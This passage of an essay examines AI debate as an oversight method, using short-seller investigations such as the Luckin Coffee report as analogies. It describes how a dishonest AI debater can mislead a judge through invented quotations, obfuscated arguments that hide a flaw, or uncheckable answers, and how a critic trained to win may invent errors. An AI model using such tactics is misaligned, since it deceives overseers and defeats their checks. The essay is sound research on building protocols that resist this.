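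The sample also leaves out some of the short sellers most likely to lie. Appel and Fos exclude those who write under a pseudonym, who can drop the name once readers stop trusting it. The sample consists of named hedge funds whose campaigns attracted press coverage. These funds manage other people's money and could lose clients if they became known for false accusations. Five of them ran 193 of the 323 campaigns, so the results also partly reflect the habits of a few firms.

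### Counting customers at Luckin Coffee

A report on the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee would not have qualified for that sample, because its authors were anonymous. They had no reputation to rely on, so they gave readers evidence that could be tested.

Luckin listed its shares in New York in May 2019. On 31 January 2020 the short-selling firm Muddy Waters posted an 89-page report that an unnamed source had sent it. Muddy Waters called the work credible and disclosed that it had bet against the shares, according to The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling* (2020). The report, *Luckin Coffee* (2020), alleged that the company had overstated the number of items its stores sold per day by at least 69% in the third quarter of 2019 and at least 88% in the fourth.

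US regulators could not simply look at the books. As The Wire China's *The Big China Short* (2020) explains, they have no access to accounting documents in China. The authors of the report estimated the sales from outside instead:

1. They sent 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time staff to sit in stores from opening to closing. The staff filmed the collection counter and counted the customers who picked up orders and the bags that couriers took away.
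2. They threw out any day with more than ten minutes of missing video. This left 981 of 1,832 store-days, with 11,260 hours of video from 620 stores in 38 cities.
3. They found an average of 251.2 orders on weekdays and 199.4 at weekends. Some stores close for part of the weekend, so they counted 1.79 weekend days per week: (5 × 251.2 + 1.79 × 199.4) / 7 ≈ 230 orders a day.
4. They collected 25,843 receipts from 10,119 customers, which showed an average of 1.14 items per order. That gives 230 × 1.14, or about 263 items per store per day.
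5. They compared this with the company's own figures. Luckin had reported 444 items for the third quarter, 69% more than 263. Its revenue forecast for the fourth quarter implied between 483 and 506, which is about 88% more.

The arithmetic is simple, but the sample may not represent the whole company. Luckin's staff had told some observers to leave, which was one reason for the 851 discarded days. If busy stores did this more often, the average would be too low. To address this, the Luckin report lists the cities and types of location for the discarded days, which were broadly similar to those for the days kept. Counting also began only in the fourth quarter, so the claim about the third quarter assumes that stores had not been much busier a few months earlier. In support, the report cites a data firm's figures on the Luckin app, which had 11% fewer daily users per store in the third quarter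 than during the count.

Another of their tests needed almost no resources. Luckin gave each order a pick-up number, and a store's numbers normally rose by one with each order. Anyone could estimate a day's sales by placing one order at opening and another at closing, then subtracting the first number from the second. But a notice they reproduced told store managers that the numbers would start to skip from 23 November. They compared the numbers with their own counts on 151 store-days and found that the numbers overstated orders by an average of 106 a day. They encouraged investors to repeat a shorter version of the test by sitting in a store for half an hour to an hour, counting the orders that left, and placing an order at the beginning and end.

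| Claim | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Stores handled about 230 orders a day | Yes at a few stores, but a national count would take a large staff |
| An average order had 1.14 items | Yes, from receipts the authors posted online, though not how they had selected them |
| These figures imply far fewer than 444 items | Yes, by multiplying |
| Stores were no busier in the third quarter | Only with the app data |
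| Pick-up numbers skipped | Yes, with two orders and up to an hour |
| Luckin's accounts contained invented sales | Not directly, without access to the accounts |

Luckin could have settled the first claim itself. According to the short report, each store had eight surveillance cameras, so an investor or auditor could have asked it for footage from randomly chosen stores and counted the customers.

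Luckin instead called its data authentic and the report groundless and malicious, according to Yicai Global's *Luckin Coffee Denies Fraud But Shares Slide Further Amid Short Selling*. *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations* (Ding, 2020) notes that another short seller, Citron Research, defended the company. The shares fell by as much as 11% on the day Muddy Waters posted the report. They closed the next trading day at $31.35, still 84% above their $17 IPO price, so investors did not regard the fraud as proven.

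In early April, Luckin admitted that it had vastly overstated its sales. The Wire China describes this as confirming one key finding, so the admission does not confirm everything else in the 89-page report. The case is an example of how an outsider can make a hidden fact checkable. But it is well known because the accusers turned out to be right, so it can't be used to estimate how often detailed reports are correct.

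### Verified quotations

In the debate experiments, verified quotations are the closest thing to those posted receipts. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the judge had not read the story, so a debater could have made up a convenient scene. To prevent this, the software highlighted text that debaters had copied word for word from the story. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including at most 250 characters of quotation. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen about 3.5% of the story.

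In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) automated the checking of quotations used by language-model debaters. When a debater marked a passage as a quotation, a program searched the story for an exact match and labeled the passage verified or unverified. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story, not that they answer the question or that the next sentence doesn't reverse their meaning. Consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues quoted more new text per round than the two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), but their judges were right less often. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

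An opponent who has read the story can supply the missing passage, but only after noticing that it matters. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that when their human judges got a debate wrong, the usual cause was a weak case for the right answer, often because the debater had picked poor quotations.

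Overall, judges were most accurate after debate. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For language-model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

Khan and colleagues also tested how much the quotations contributed. Judges did worse when debaters could write arguments but not quote, and did best when debaters could only quote. This suggests that the debaters' own prose helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept the prose in their main experiments because it is more natural for human readers. Some language-model judges also gave weight to unverified quotations, although they were instructed not to. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

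### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

Debate could give a judge evidence that the judge cannot otherwise see, or help the judge reason about evidence already in view. Short sellers do both. They produce new evidence when they film coffee shops, but they need only read carefully to point out that two numbers in a published balance sheet cannot both be right.

The experiments on stories mix the two effects, because every useful quotation also gives the judge a piece of the hidden text. Kenton and colleagues separated them in 2024, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, and a program verified their quotations. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

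When the article was hidden, judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone, but no better than judges who were given the article. When nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but Kenton and colleagues regard consultancy as a weak baseline.

This made the earlier successes look less impressive, because much of the benefit could have come from passing the judge parts of a text that it was not allowed to read. The figures from Khan and colleagues are consistent with this. Their best language-model judge was right 75.6% of the time after a debate and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. An overseer who can give the judge the relevant document should probably do that first, and use debate only when the document is too long or too difficult for the judge to use.

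Michael and colleagues found no benefit from debate when GPT-4 played the debaters. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. But GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Khan and colleagues later got much better results with a newer version of GPT-4 by generating 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one. The earlier failure was therefore probably due in part to the debaters rather than the format.

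Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk reviewing these experiments, Michael pointed out that the AI judge had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so the comparison with consultancy favored debate too much. When Michael and others then repeated the test with a better-calibrated judge and models they had trained to debate, the judge still became more accurate as the debaters improved.

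By the end of 2024, the case for debate was reasonably good when evidence was hidden from the judge and poor when it was visible. In the 2026 experiments by Elasky and colleagues, however, judges could see everything and a critic still helped in three of five pairings. The models were far more capable than in earlier studies, the critic could agree with a correct answer instead of having to attack it, and the disputed programs and puzzles gave the critic something definite to point at. Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences contributed.

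### Choices for a protocol

The first choice is what the critic has to submit. A judge can test "on input 7 the program prints 12, and the correct output is 13", but not "this answer is poorly supported". A protocol could require the critic to name one error, say where it is, and say what result would refute the objection. *Luckin Coffee* contained five pieces of "smoking gun" evidence, six red flags and five flaws in the business model. One red flag was that a director had served on the boards of other companies with poor records, which could also be true of a director at an honest company. If the report had been limited to one objection, it would presumably have been the store count, which was evidence about sales, the subject of the company's later admission.

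This rule will miss some bad answers. A research plan may have a dozen small weaknesses but no single fatal error, and a very broad claim may need splitting into smaller ones before anybody can test it. Omissions are easier to handle, because the critic can point to the passage or test result that the proposer left out.

To check a disputed claim, the critic needs access to the same records and tools as the proposer. The Luckin investigators used about 1,500 people to reconstruct figures that the company could have read from its own order system. A critic that sees only the final answer might have to repeat hours of work to discover a failed test that the proposer didn't mention. Equal access should therefore include the tests the proposer ran and chose not to report. The evidence for giving the critic more access comes mostly from markets.

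The judge should also run the check, or have a trusted program run it, rather than rely on either party's account of the result. The debate protocol Bowman presented in 2023 required that the judge be able to check the evidence. Khan and colleagues expect the tools to differ by subject, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Their judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, so having the software delete such quotations would be safer than asking the judge to ignore them. The judge should be able to read the text around a quotation as well.

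Letting the judge choose some of the test cases would also help. A proposer that picks its own examples can pick the ones that work, just as a company can show visitors its busiest shop. An investor who chooses which Luckin store to visit is much harder to fool. The judge still has to decide whether the check is relevant to the question, since a program can pass every test the judge thinks of and fail one that nobody tried.

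Ignoring objections that nobody can check would mean missing many valid ones. By Appel and Fos's figures, more than half of the campaigns that later events confirmed had made allegations that were unverifiable when the fund announced them. But if such objections count in full, a critic can win by raising vague doubts about everything. Bowman's protocol lets the judge decline to decide when neither side makes a compelling case. Someone using debate to answer a single question could then receive the answer marked as unresolved, with the objection attached, and look for better evidence.

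If the proposer isn't penalized for unresolved debates during training, it may learn to write answers that nobody can check. It should therefore receive less reward for an unresolved answer than for an accepted one, and the developer should watch whether the share of unresolved debates rises over time.

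## Keeping refutation cheap enough to happen

A critic may never find an error because looking for it takes too much work, even when good evidence is available and the judge is willing to check it. Counting Luckin's customers, for example, took far more work than overstating its sales.

### When an investigation pays

Suppose, with invented figures, that a short seller would have to spend $500,000 researching a company. A successful campaign would then earn $2 million on the shares, and a failed one would lose $400,000. If *p* is the chance of success, the seller breaks even when

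2,000,000*p* − 400,000(1 − *p*) = 500,000

This gives *p* = 0.375, so a seller who estimates a lower chance of success should leave the company alone, even if it looks suspicious.

Small changes in cost move this threshold a lot. Borrowing fees of $300,000 would raise it to 50%. If the accounts were so complicated that the research cost $1 million, the seller would need a 58% chance even without the fees. If the research cost $2 million, a seller who was certain to succeed would only break even. A dishonest company can therefore protect a false claim without making it more believable, for instance by routing sales through subsidiaries that an investigator has to trace one by one. Frauds at small companies are also safer from short sellers, who can't earn $2 million by betting against a company that is worth very little.

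The seller pays for the research before knowing what it will show. Once the $500,000 is spent, publishing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in six. High research costs therefore discourage sellers from starting investigations much more than from publishing weak reports.

### Right, but out of money

Costs other than research also keep traders from correcting wrong prices. Gromb and Vayanos's survey lists risk, the cost of selling short, margin requirements and limits on the capital a trader can raise. The last two can force a trader out of a position that would eventually have made money.

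*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) illustrates this with a trade that looks almost free of risk. Exchanges in London and Frankfurt sell practically the same contract on German government bonds, at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits totaling 6,500 marks. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader makes 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there demands 5,000 marks at once. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the two prices will eventually meet.

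The problem gets worse when the trader manages other people's money. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, outside investors don't understand the strategy and judge the manager by past returns. If the fund ends a period with a fraction *x* of its starting value, it has a fraction *ax* + 1 − *a* left to invest in the next, where *a* measures how strongly investors react to returns. With *a* = 2, a 10% loss shrinks the fund by 20%, because investors withdraw another 10% of its starting value.

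The fund therefore shrinks just when the price is furthest from its true value and the possible profit is largest. The investors are being reasonable, because they can't tell bad luck from a lack of skill. A manager who expects this will also bet less in the first place. This happens even though the price in the model is certain to return to its true value in the last period. A short seller who suspects fraud has no such guarantee, so the pressure to give up should be greater.

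Small short sellers can operate with less capital by publishing what they know, so that the company's existing shareholders sell. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 such campaigns in the US from 2006 to 2011. Views of the companies' SEC filings jumped, shareholders sold, and the companies lost a combined $14.8 billion in market value. Ljungqvist and Qian conclude that even extreme obstacles to short selling need not stop traders from correcting a price.

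This is good evidence that a short seller with little money can move a price after finding something. It is weaker evidence of how much the investigation costs, because the sample contains only campaigns that somebody launched and omits investigations that were too expensive to begin.

An AI critic uses computing time and the judge's attention, whereas a short seller pays borrowing fees. The critic's closest equivalent to being forced out by a margin call is reaching a limit on its tokens or turns. By analogy with the short-selling campaigns Ljungqvist and Qian studied, a critic with a small budget could still do well if others can easily confirm what it finds. But it first has to find the error, and a clever proposer can make that almost impossible.

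### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

One failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. Longer arguments are harder to refute, because the critic may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a proposer claims that 8,633 is prime and supports this by saying it has no factor from 2 to 40 and none from 41 to 92. (Checking up to 92 is enough, because a number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root.) The second statement is false, since 8,633 is 89 × 97, and a critic can discover this quickly.

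Now suppose the number has several hundred digits. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to find them in a reasonable time. The proposer again divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range is empty. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so it picks a range and the proposer divides that one further. The debate will almost certainly end on a small range that is in fact empty, and the judge will wrongly side with the proposer.

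This is an obfuscated argument, and the liar doesn't have to know where the flaw is either. There is even a recipe for making one. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks some statement A that neither side can settle, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false (counting a conditional with a false premise as true, as logicians do). The critic would have to settle A to find out which. The proposer can defend each assertion in the same way, using a new unsettled statement. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, so a critic that picks one at random will nearly always pick a true one.

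The judge can't give much weight to the critic's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, correct argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the problem to experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020, in which obfuscated arguments arose naturally when people debated physics questions. Nobody knows how common such arguments would be in debates between AI models. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) is a shorter account of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work. In the discussion of it, Barnes thought it plausible that obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most false claims. Irving replied that experiments since the original proposal had been too weak to detect the problem. The lack of reported cases is therefore not very reassuring.

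### Writing out every step

One remedy is to require the proposer to write out its complete reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024). The critic reads the reasoning and points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

Obfuscation fails here because the proposer can't hide a large amount of work behind a single claim. In the factoring example, the proposer would have to write out every division, and the critic could check each one against its own. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest side needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, the logarithmic factor is about 20. The number of human judgments does not depend on the length of the reasoning.

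The motivating example is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. A person can't read a whole contract every time a model in training produces one. If the model has justified each passage, though, the person needs to read only the few sentences that the critic disputes.

The difficulty is producing the complete reasoning. A model may reach an answer by shortcuts that nobody else can follow, and a version that a person could judge may be many times longer. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. This is like requiring a company to publish every invoice along with its accounts. A false invoice would be much easier to find, but somebody would have to prepare and read every invoice.

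### Stating doubts instead of finding the flaw

Prover–estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, is designed to avoid writing everything out. The critic (the "estimator") no longer has to say which part of the argument is wrong. It only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. The proposer splits its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The critic gives probabilities for them. These can be linked, so it may say that each of 100 subclaims is 99% likely to be true but that they can't all be.
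3. The proposer picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. At the end, a human judge decides whether the last small claim is true.

The proposer is rewarded mainly for predicting the direction of the critic's errors, and larger errors bring larger rewards. In the factoring example, one factor is hidden in one of 100 ranges, so the critic can give each range a 99% chance of being empty. The proposer can't locate the factor either, so whichever range it picks is almost certainly empty. The critic's estimate is then off by one percentage point, and the proposer gets almost no reward. The critic therefore benefits when neither side can find the flaw, a situation that previously helped the liar.

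Honest code review works a little like this. A reviewer who can't find a bug may still be able to say which parts of a program are likely to contain one, and ask for tests. If the author can supply enough tests, the reviewer's doubts about any single one don't matter much.

Small errors in judging individual tests would matter if the program's correctness depended on every test at once. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of which must be right. A dishonest critic can get the conclusion rejected by doubting each step by one percentage point. Because the critic is never far wrong about any one step, the honest proposer has almost no error to point out.

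Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest proposer only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. A small *ρ* means a sturdy argument. True claims with only delicate arguments may lose, but the protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability. (The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.)

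The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong. Another limit is that the critic's work can grow in proportion to 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten, so using 100 ranges, as in the illustration above, would be infeasible as a general design.

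The proof also shows only that a good critic exists for any given proposer, not that ordinary training can find one. It constructs this critic by repeatedly correcting the critic's probabilities against the true answers, which a real developer wouldn't have.

### A failed attempt to train the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested debate between small language models on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The proposer and the critic started from the same Llama model with one billion parameters. Stronger commercial models judged the final subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

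Guan and Hou ran training for up to 100 rounds. In every round, they trained the critic to reduce its Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. (Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and a perfect forecaster would score 0.) They updated the proposer every fifth round, using reinforcement learning.

Neither model learned much. The critic's score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days.

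A transcript from the three-billion-parameter model helps explain the failure. The proposer's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the critic gave each a probability of about 50%, even though it had access to the passage. Because the subclaims were mostly irrelevant, checking one provided almost no evidence about the answer. The rewards were therefore mostly noise, and the models had little to learn from.

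Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can teach, not just from limited scale. Their evidence doesn't settle this, because they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power as likely causes, and a schedule of 100 rounds gives the proposer only about 20 updates. They did show that rewarding the right behavior isn't enough if the models can't yet play the debate game.

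They didn't test obfuscation, because none of their debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw. The protocol could therefore still work or fail at its intended purpose. They sensibly suggest that the next attempt make the final checks reliable, train the critic alone on well-formed subclaims until its probabilities are good, and only then train the two models together.

### Checking one piece at random

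*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol that requires even less of the critic. It drops the probability estimates and lets the critic choose a subclaim at random, provided the argument is sturdy enough for random checks to work.

Suppose a proposer says that most of the 99 published studies on some question are sound and support its conclusion, and names 66 that it says do. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 studies are sound and supportive, so at least 17 of the 66 must fail. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a bad one, even if it has no idea which studies are bad.

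If the proposer names only 50 studies, a single bad one can overturn the majority, and a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding it. The critic can then object that the argument is too fragile. If the critic is right, the proposer loses immediately.

| Studies said to hold, out of 99 | Fewest that must be false if the majority claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a false one | Sensitivity |
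|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the measure of fragility that both sides use. For a majority vote, it is one divided by the chance in the column before it. Li and colleagues use a more general definition, *fractional block sensitivity*, which also works when some subclaims matter more than others. Each subclaim *i* gets a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity *ρ* is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. In the example with 66 studies, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

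The critic picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a combined weight of at least 1, so the chance of picking one of them is at least 1/*ρ*.

Exaggerating doesn't help a liar avoid detection. Claiming that all 99 studies hold makes the argument look very sturdy, but at least 50 of those claims must then be false, so checking one at random will expose a false claim about half the time.

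Deciding whether a single study is sound may also be too hard for the judge, so the proposer splits that claim too, and the critic checks the fragility of the new split and picks a subclaim again. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels of splitting, the critic picks a false subclaim at every level with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. When that happens, the judge sees one small false claim and rejects it.

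A 1-in-64 chance of being caught is not much of a deterrent to lying, but the two sides can repeat the debate. After *n* runs, the chance of catching the lie at least once is at least 1 − (63/64)ⁿ, which passes 95% at 191 runs. Each run needs one human judgment, so this takes 191 judgments. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking every claim at the bottom level would take 99³, or 970,299.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on how sturdy and how deep the argument is. Twenty-three runs would be enough with a sensitivity of 2, but about 3,070 would be needed with a sensitivity of 4 and five levels.

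These guarantees are stronger than those of the 2025 protocol. They hold for each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for either side whatever the other does. That should make training easier, although nobody has yet reported trying it. The critic is now more like an auditor drawing invoices at random than a short seller following a suspicion, and it doesn't use anything it might know about which study is weak.

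The calculation assumes that the human judge is always right about the small claims. Suppose judges err 2% of the time. Over 191 runs, an honest proposer would then lose about four times because of judging errors, while a liar who did as well as the theorem allows would lose about seven times. Those counts would make it hard to tell the two apart. Having three people judge each claim and taking the majority would cut the error rate to about 0.1%, but only if they err independently, so it wouldn't help with a mistake that most people share.

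### How many checks are unavoidable

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose that every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, that there are *d* levels, and that the small claims at the bottom are all different. Then a checker needs at least (1 − 2*δ*)*ρᵈ* human judgments to keep its probability of error to at most *δ*, whether the conclusion is true or false. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, the minimum is 58. The 191 runs above are within a small factor of this, and both numbers grow in the same way as arguments get deeper.

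The limit holds even if the critic is honest and can see the whole argument. It applies to the critic and judge combined, so it covers the critic's predictions of what a person would say as well as the judgments people actually make. It therefore doesn't contradict the 2024 protocol, in which the judge checks very little but the critic may have to examine every step.

The proof depends on treating human judgment as a black box. The checker can ask a person a question and get an answer, but can't use any knowledge of how the person reached it. Some classical proof systems in computer science are more powerful because they use the code of the computation they are checking. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help. People's judgments follow patterns, and a protocol that could safely exploit those patterns might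 need fewer checks.

If random checks are enough, oversight may not need a critic at all. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols with only a proposer and a judge. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that a developer may not be able to count on either condition. In their main setting, the conclusion has to stay the same even if a small fraction of the human answers behind it are wrong. The proposer commits to its answers near the start, and the judge spot-checks them. In the most efficient version, the number of checks is roughly proportional to one divided by that fraction, so a conclusion that would hold even if 1% of the answers were wrong needs a few hundred checks at most if the constant is small.

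Chen and colleagues' approach works only if everyone has agreed in advance on the exact procedure for getting from the answers to the conclusion. Li and colleagues let the proposer build its argument during the debate, which is closer to how a model would defend a research report. But where the procedure is fixed, Chen and colleagues' approach is a serious alternative to adding a critic.

### Claims that one error can overturn

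These spot-checking methods all work poorly when a conclusion depends on every one of many answers being right, because the judge then has to check nearly all of them, with or without a critic.

A mathematical proof is the clearest example. If it has 99 steps and each is necessary, its sensitivity is 99, and checking one step at random has about a 1% chance of finding a single bad step. Asking several people to judge each step would make the judgments more reliable, but the proof would still fail if one step were false. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language such as Lean so a computer can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using debate for the vaguer parts of an argument and machine-checked proofs for the mathematics.

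Many practical claims have the same weakness but no such checker. A contract can fail because of one comma. "This program has no security holes" is false if it has one. An accusation that money passed from a company to its chairman through five intermediaries fails if one of the transfers didn't happen. The Luckin investigators' main claim was much less vulnerable to a single error because it rested on an average over 981 days of counting in individual stores. Miscounting a few of those days would hardly have changed the average.

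The form of the argument matters as well as the subject. The proposer needs only one stable argument, even if many others are fragile. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better by offering several independent lines of evidence. A proposer could also make a weaker claim. If only 52 of 99 studies support a drug, "the evidence is about evenly divided" may be easier to defend than "most studies support it", and is probably more useful to the reader.

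A proposer can easily overstate how independent its pieces of evidence are. Twenty news articles that all repeat one press release are a single piece of evidence, and presenting them as 20 makes the argument look much stronger than it is. The judge has to notice this when deciding whether the subclaims support the conclusion, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how well people can do so.

Some correct answers may have no argument of the right form. In an example Barnes mentions, a model might learn to translate a language from a large amount of untranslated text. It could correctly interpret a sentence from thousands of faint patterns, none of which a person could judge separately. An honest proposer would then lose under the sensitivity rule, just as investors may avoid a sound company because they can't follow its accounts.

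## Rewarding the critic for being right

A critic that has the resources to look for errors may still do better by inventing them. A short seller who publicly accuses a company profits when the share price falls, whether or not the accusation is true. Similarly, a critic in debate training earns reward when the judge agrees with it, even if it is wrong. This is mainly a problem in training, where a critic will learn whatever wins over thousands of rewarded debates.

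### Price reversals after anonymous attacks

If a false accusation drives a share price down, the price should recover once investors learn that the accusation was false. Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, looked for this pattern after articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where investors post their analysis of companies, often under pseudonyms. Mitts's summary of an earlier version (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a sample of 2,900 articles criticizing mid-sized and large companies. The published study covers 1,720 pseudonymous attacks from 2010 to 2017. Prices fell after these attacks and then sharply reversed.

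Authors who hide their names may choose different targets from authors who sign their work, so Mitts matched the two kinds of article by propensity score, the estimated chance that an article with given features would be pseudonymous. Before the pseudonymous articles appeared, somebody had also bought put options, which give their owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price and so gain value when the share falls. Mitts considers these purchases hard to explain as coincidence and thinks the pseudonymous authors were probably manipulating the price.

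The options show that somebody expected bad news, but an author who believed the article would have bought them too. The evidence that the articles were wrong is indirect, because it comes from the reversal in share prices. General Electric's shares also recovered after Markopolos's report, but the company later paid $200 million to settle related charges.

Mitts estimates the total mispricing at more than $20.1 billion, or about $12 million per attack, which is 0.6% of the value of a $2 billion company. This measures how far prices strayed, not what the attackers earned or what other investors lost.

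Block (2022), in *Distorting the Shorts*, rejects the whole argument. He contends that Mitts's own data show investors largely accepting the pseudonymous articles as correct, and denies that the authors' trading drives the price falls. Both men have had money at stake. Carson Block works at Muddy Waters, the firm that posted the Luckin report, and several companies that had clashed with short sellers hired Mitts after the paper came out, according to Institutional Investor's *A Top Prosecutor, a Short Seller’s Confession, and a Columbia Professor*.

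Appel and Fos found no such reversal among named hedge funds, whose targets had fallen further after 100 trading days than after 20. The two studies cover different companies and use different methods, so comparing them can't show that the different results are due to naming alone. But the results are consistent with what we would expect if named critics have more to lose.

### What a good name is worth

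Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false report would earn its author $1 million. The author's reputation earns an extra $400,000 a year for the next five years, or $2 million in total, because investors act on what the author publishes. If readers would abandon an author they caught lying, the lie pays only when the chance of getting caught is below 50%.

If the author writes under a pseudonym and can build a new one for $50,000, the lie pays even when readers are certain to discover it. Mitts argues that the reversals continue because authors can drop a discredited identity and start again.

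However, reputation doesn't always encourage honesty. A trusted author can move the price further, and so profit more from each lie. If readers rarely learn who was right, the author can exploit that trust gradually over many years. Anonymous reports are also sometimes right, as the Luckin report was, so ignoring them all would mean missing valid criticism.

An AI critic usually has no reputation to protect, because the judge reads each objection without knowing how the critic's earlier ones turned out. A developer could record how often a critic's objections proved correct, and use the record to reward the critic or advise the judge. But the record would need a steady supply of cases with known answers, and it would go out of date as training changed the critic, so a judge could end up trusting a retrained critic for an earlier version's accuracy.

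### The case against Andrew Left

Andrew Left founded Citron Research, the firm that had defended Luckin in 2020. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Andrew Left*, prosecutors charged him in July 2024 with one count of running a securities fraud scheme, 17 counts of securities fraud and one count of lying to federal investigators. They alleged profits of at least $16 million.

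On June 1, 2026, a jury convicted Left of the scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud, and acquitted him of four others. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* puts the profits at at least $21 million. It reports no verdict on the false-statement charge.

Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the case rested on Left's concealed trading plans. Prosecutors argued that he told the public one thing about a stock while preparing to trade the other way. The jury did not find that Citron's research was false, and the analysis notes that regulators later pursued some of Citron's targets for fraud.

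In one of their examples, from November 2018, Left bought options that would gain value if shares in the chipmaker Nvidia rose. Citron then announced on Twitter that it was buying Nvidia and expected the price to reach $165 before $120. The shares were trading at about $143.64. Less than two hours later, with the price around $150, Left sold everything he had bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000. The shares had risen about 5%, while Citron's target implied a rise of 15%.

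Left had disclosed that Citron might trade at any time. Prosecutors replied that Left already knew it would trade, according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*. Muddy Waters used to warn readers that it intended to close "a substantial majority" of its short position after publishing, and has since added "possibly all". As of August 25, 2026, the judge had scheduled sentencing for August 31, and Left planned to appeal. Investment Executive's *U.S. short seller convicted* notes that the SEC had brought a parallel civil case.

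The new disclaimers warn investors that a short seller may close the position within hours, but they don't make the seller's profit depend on whether the report is true. A seller who has to hold the position for a year bears more of the cost of a false report, because other investors have time to discover that it is false. Holding the position is also risky for an honest seller, who may run out of money before the price falls.

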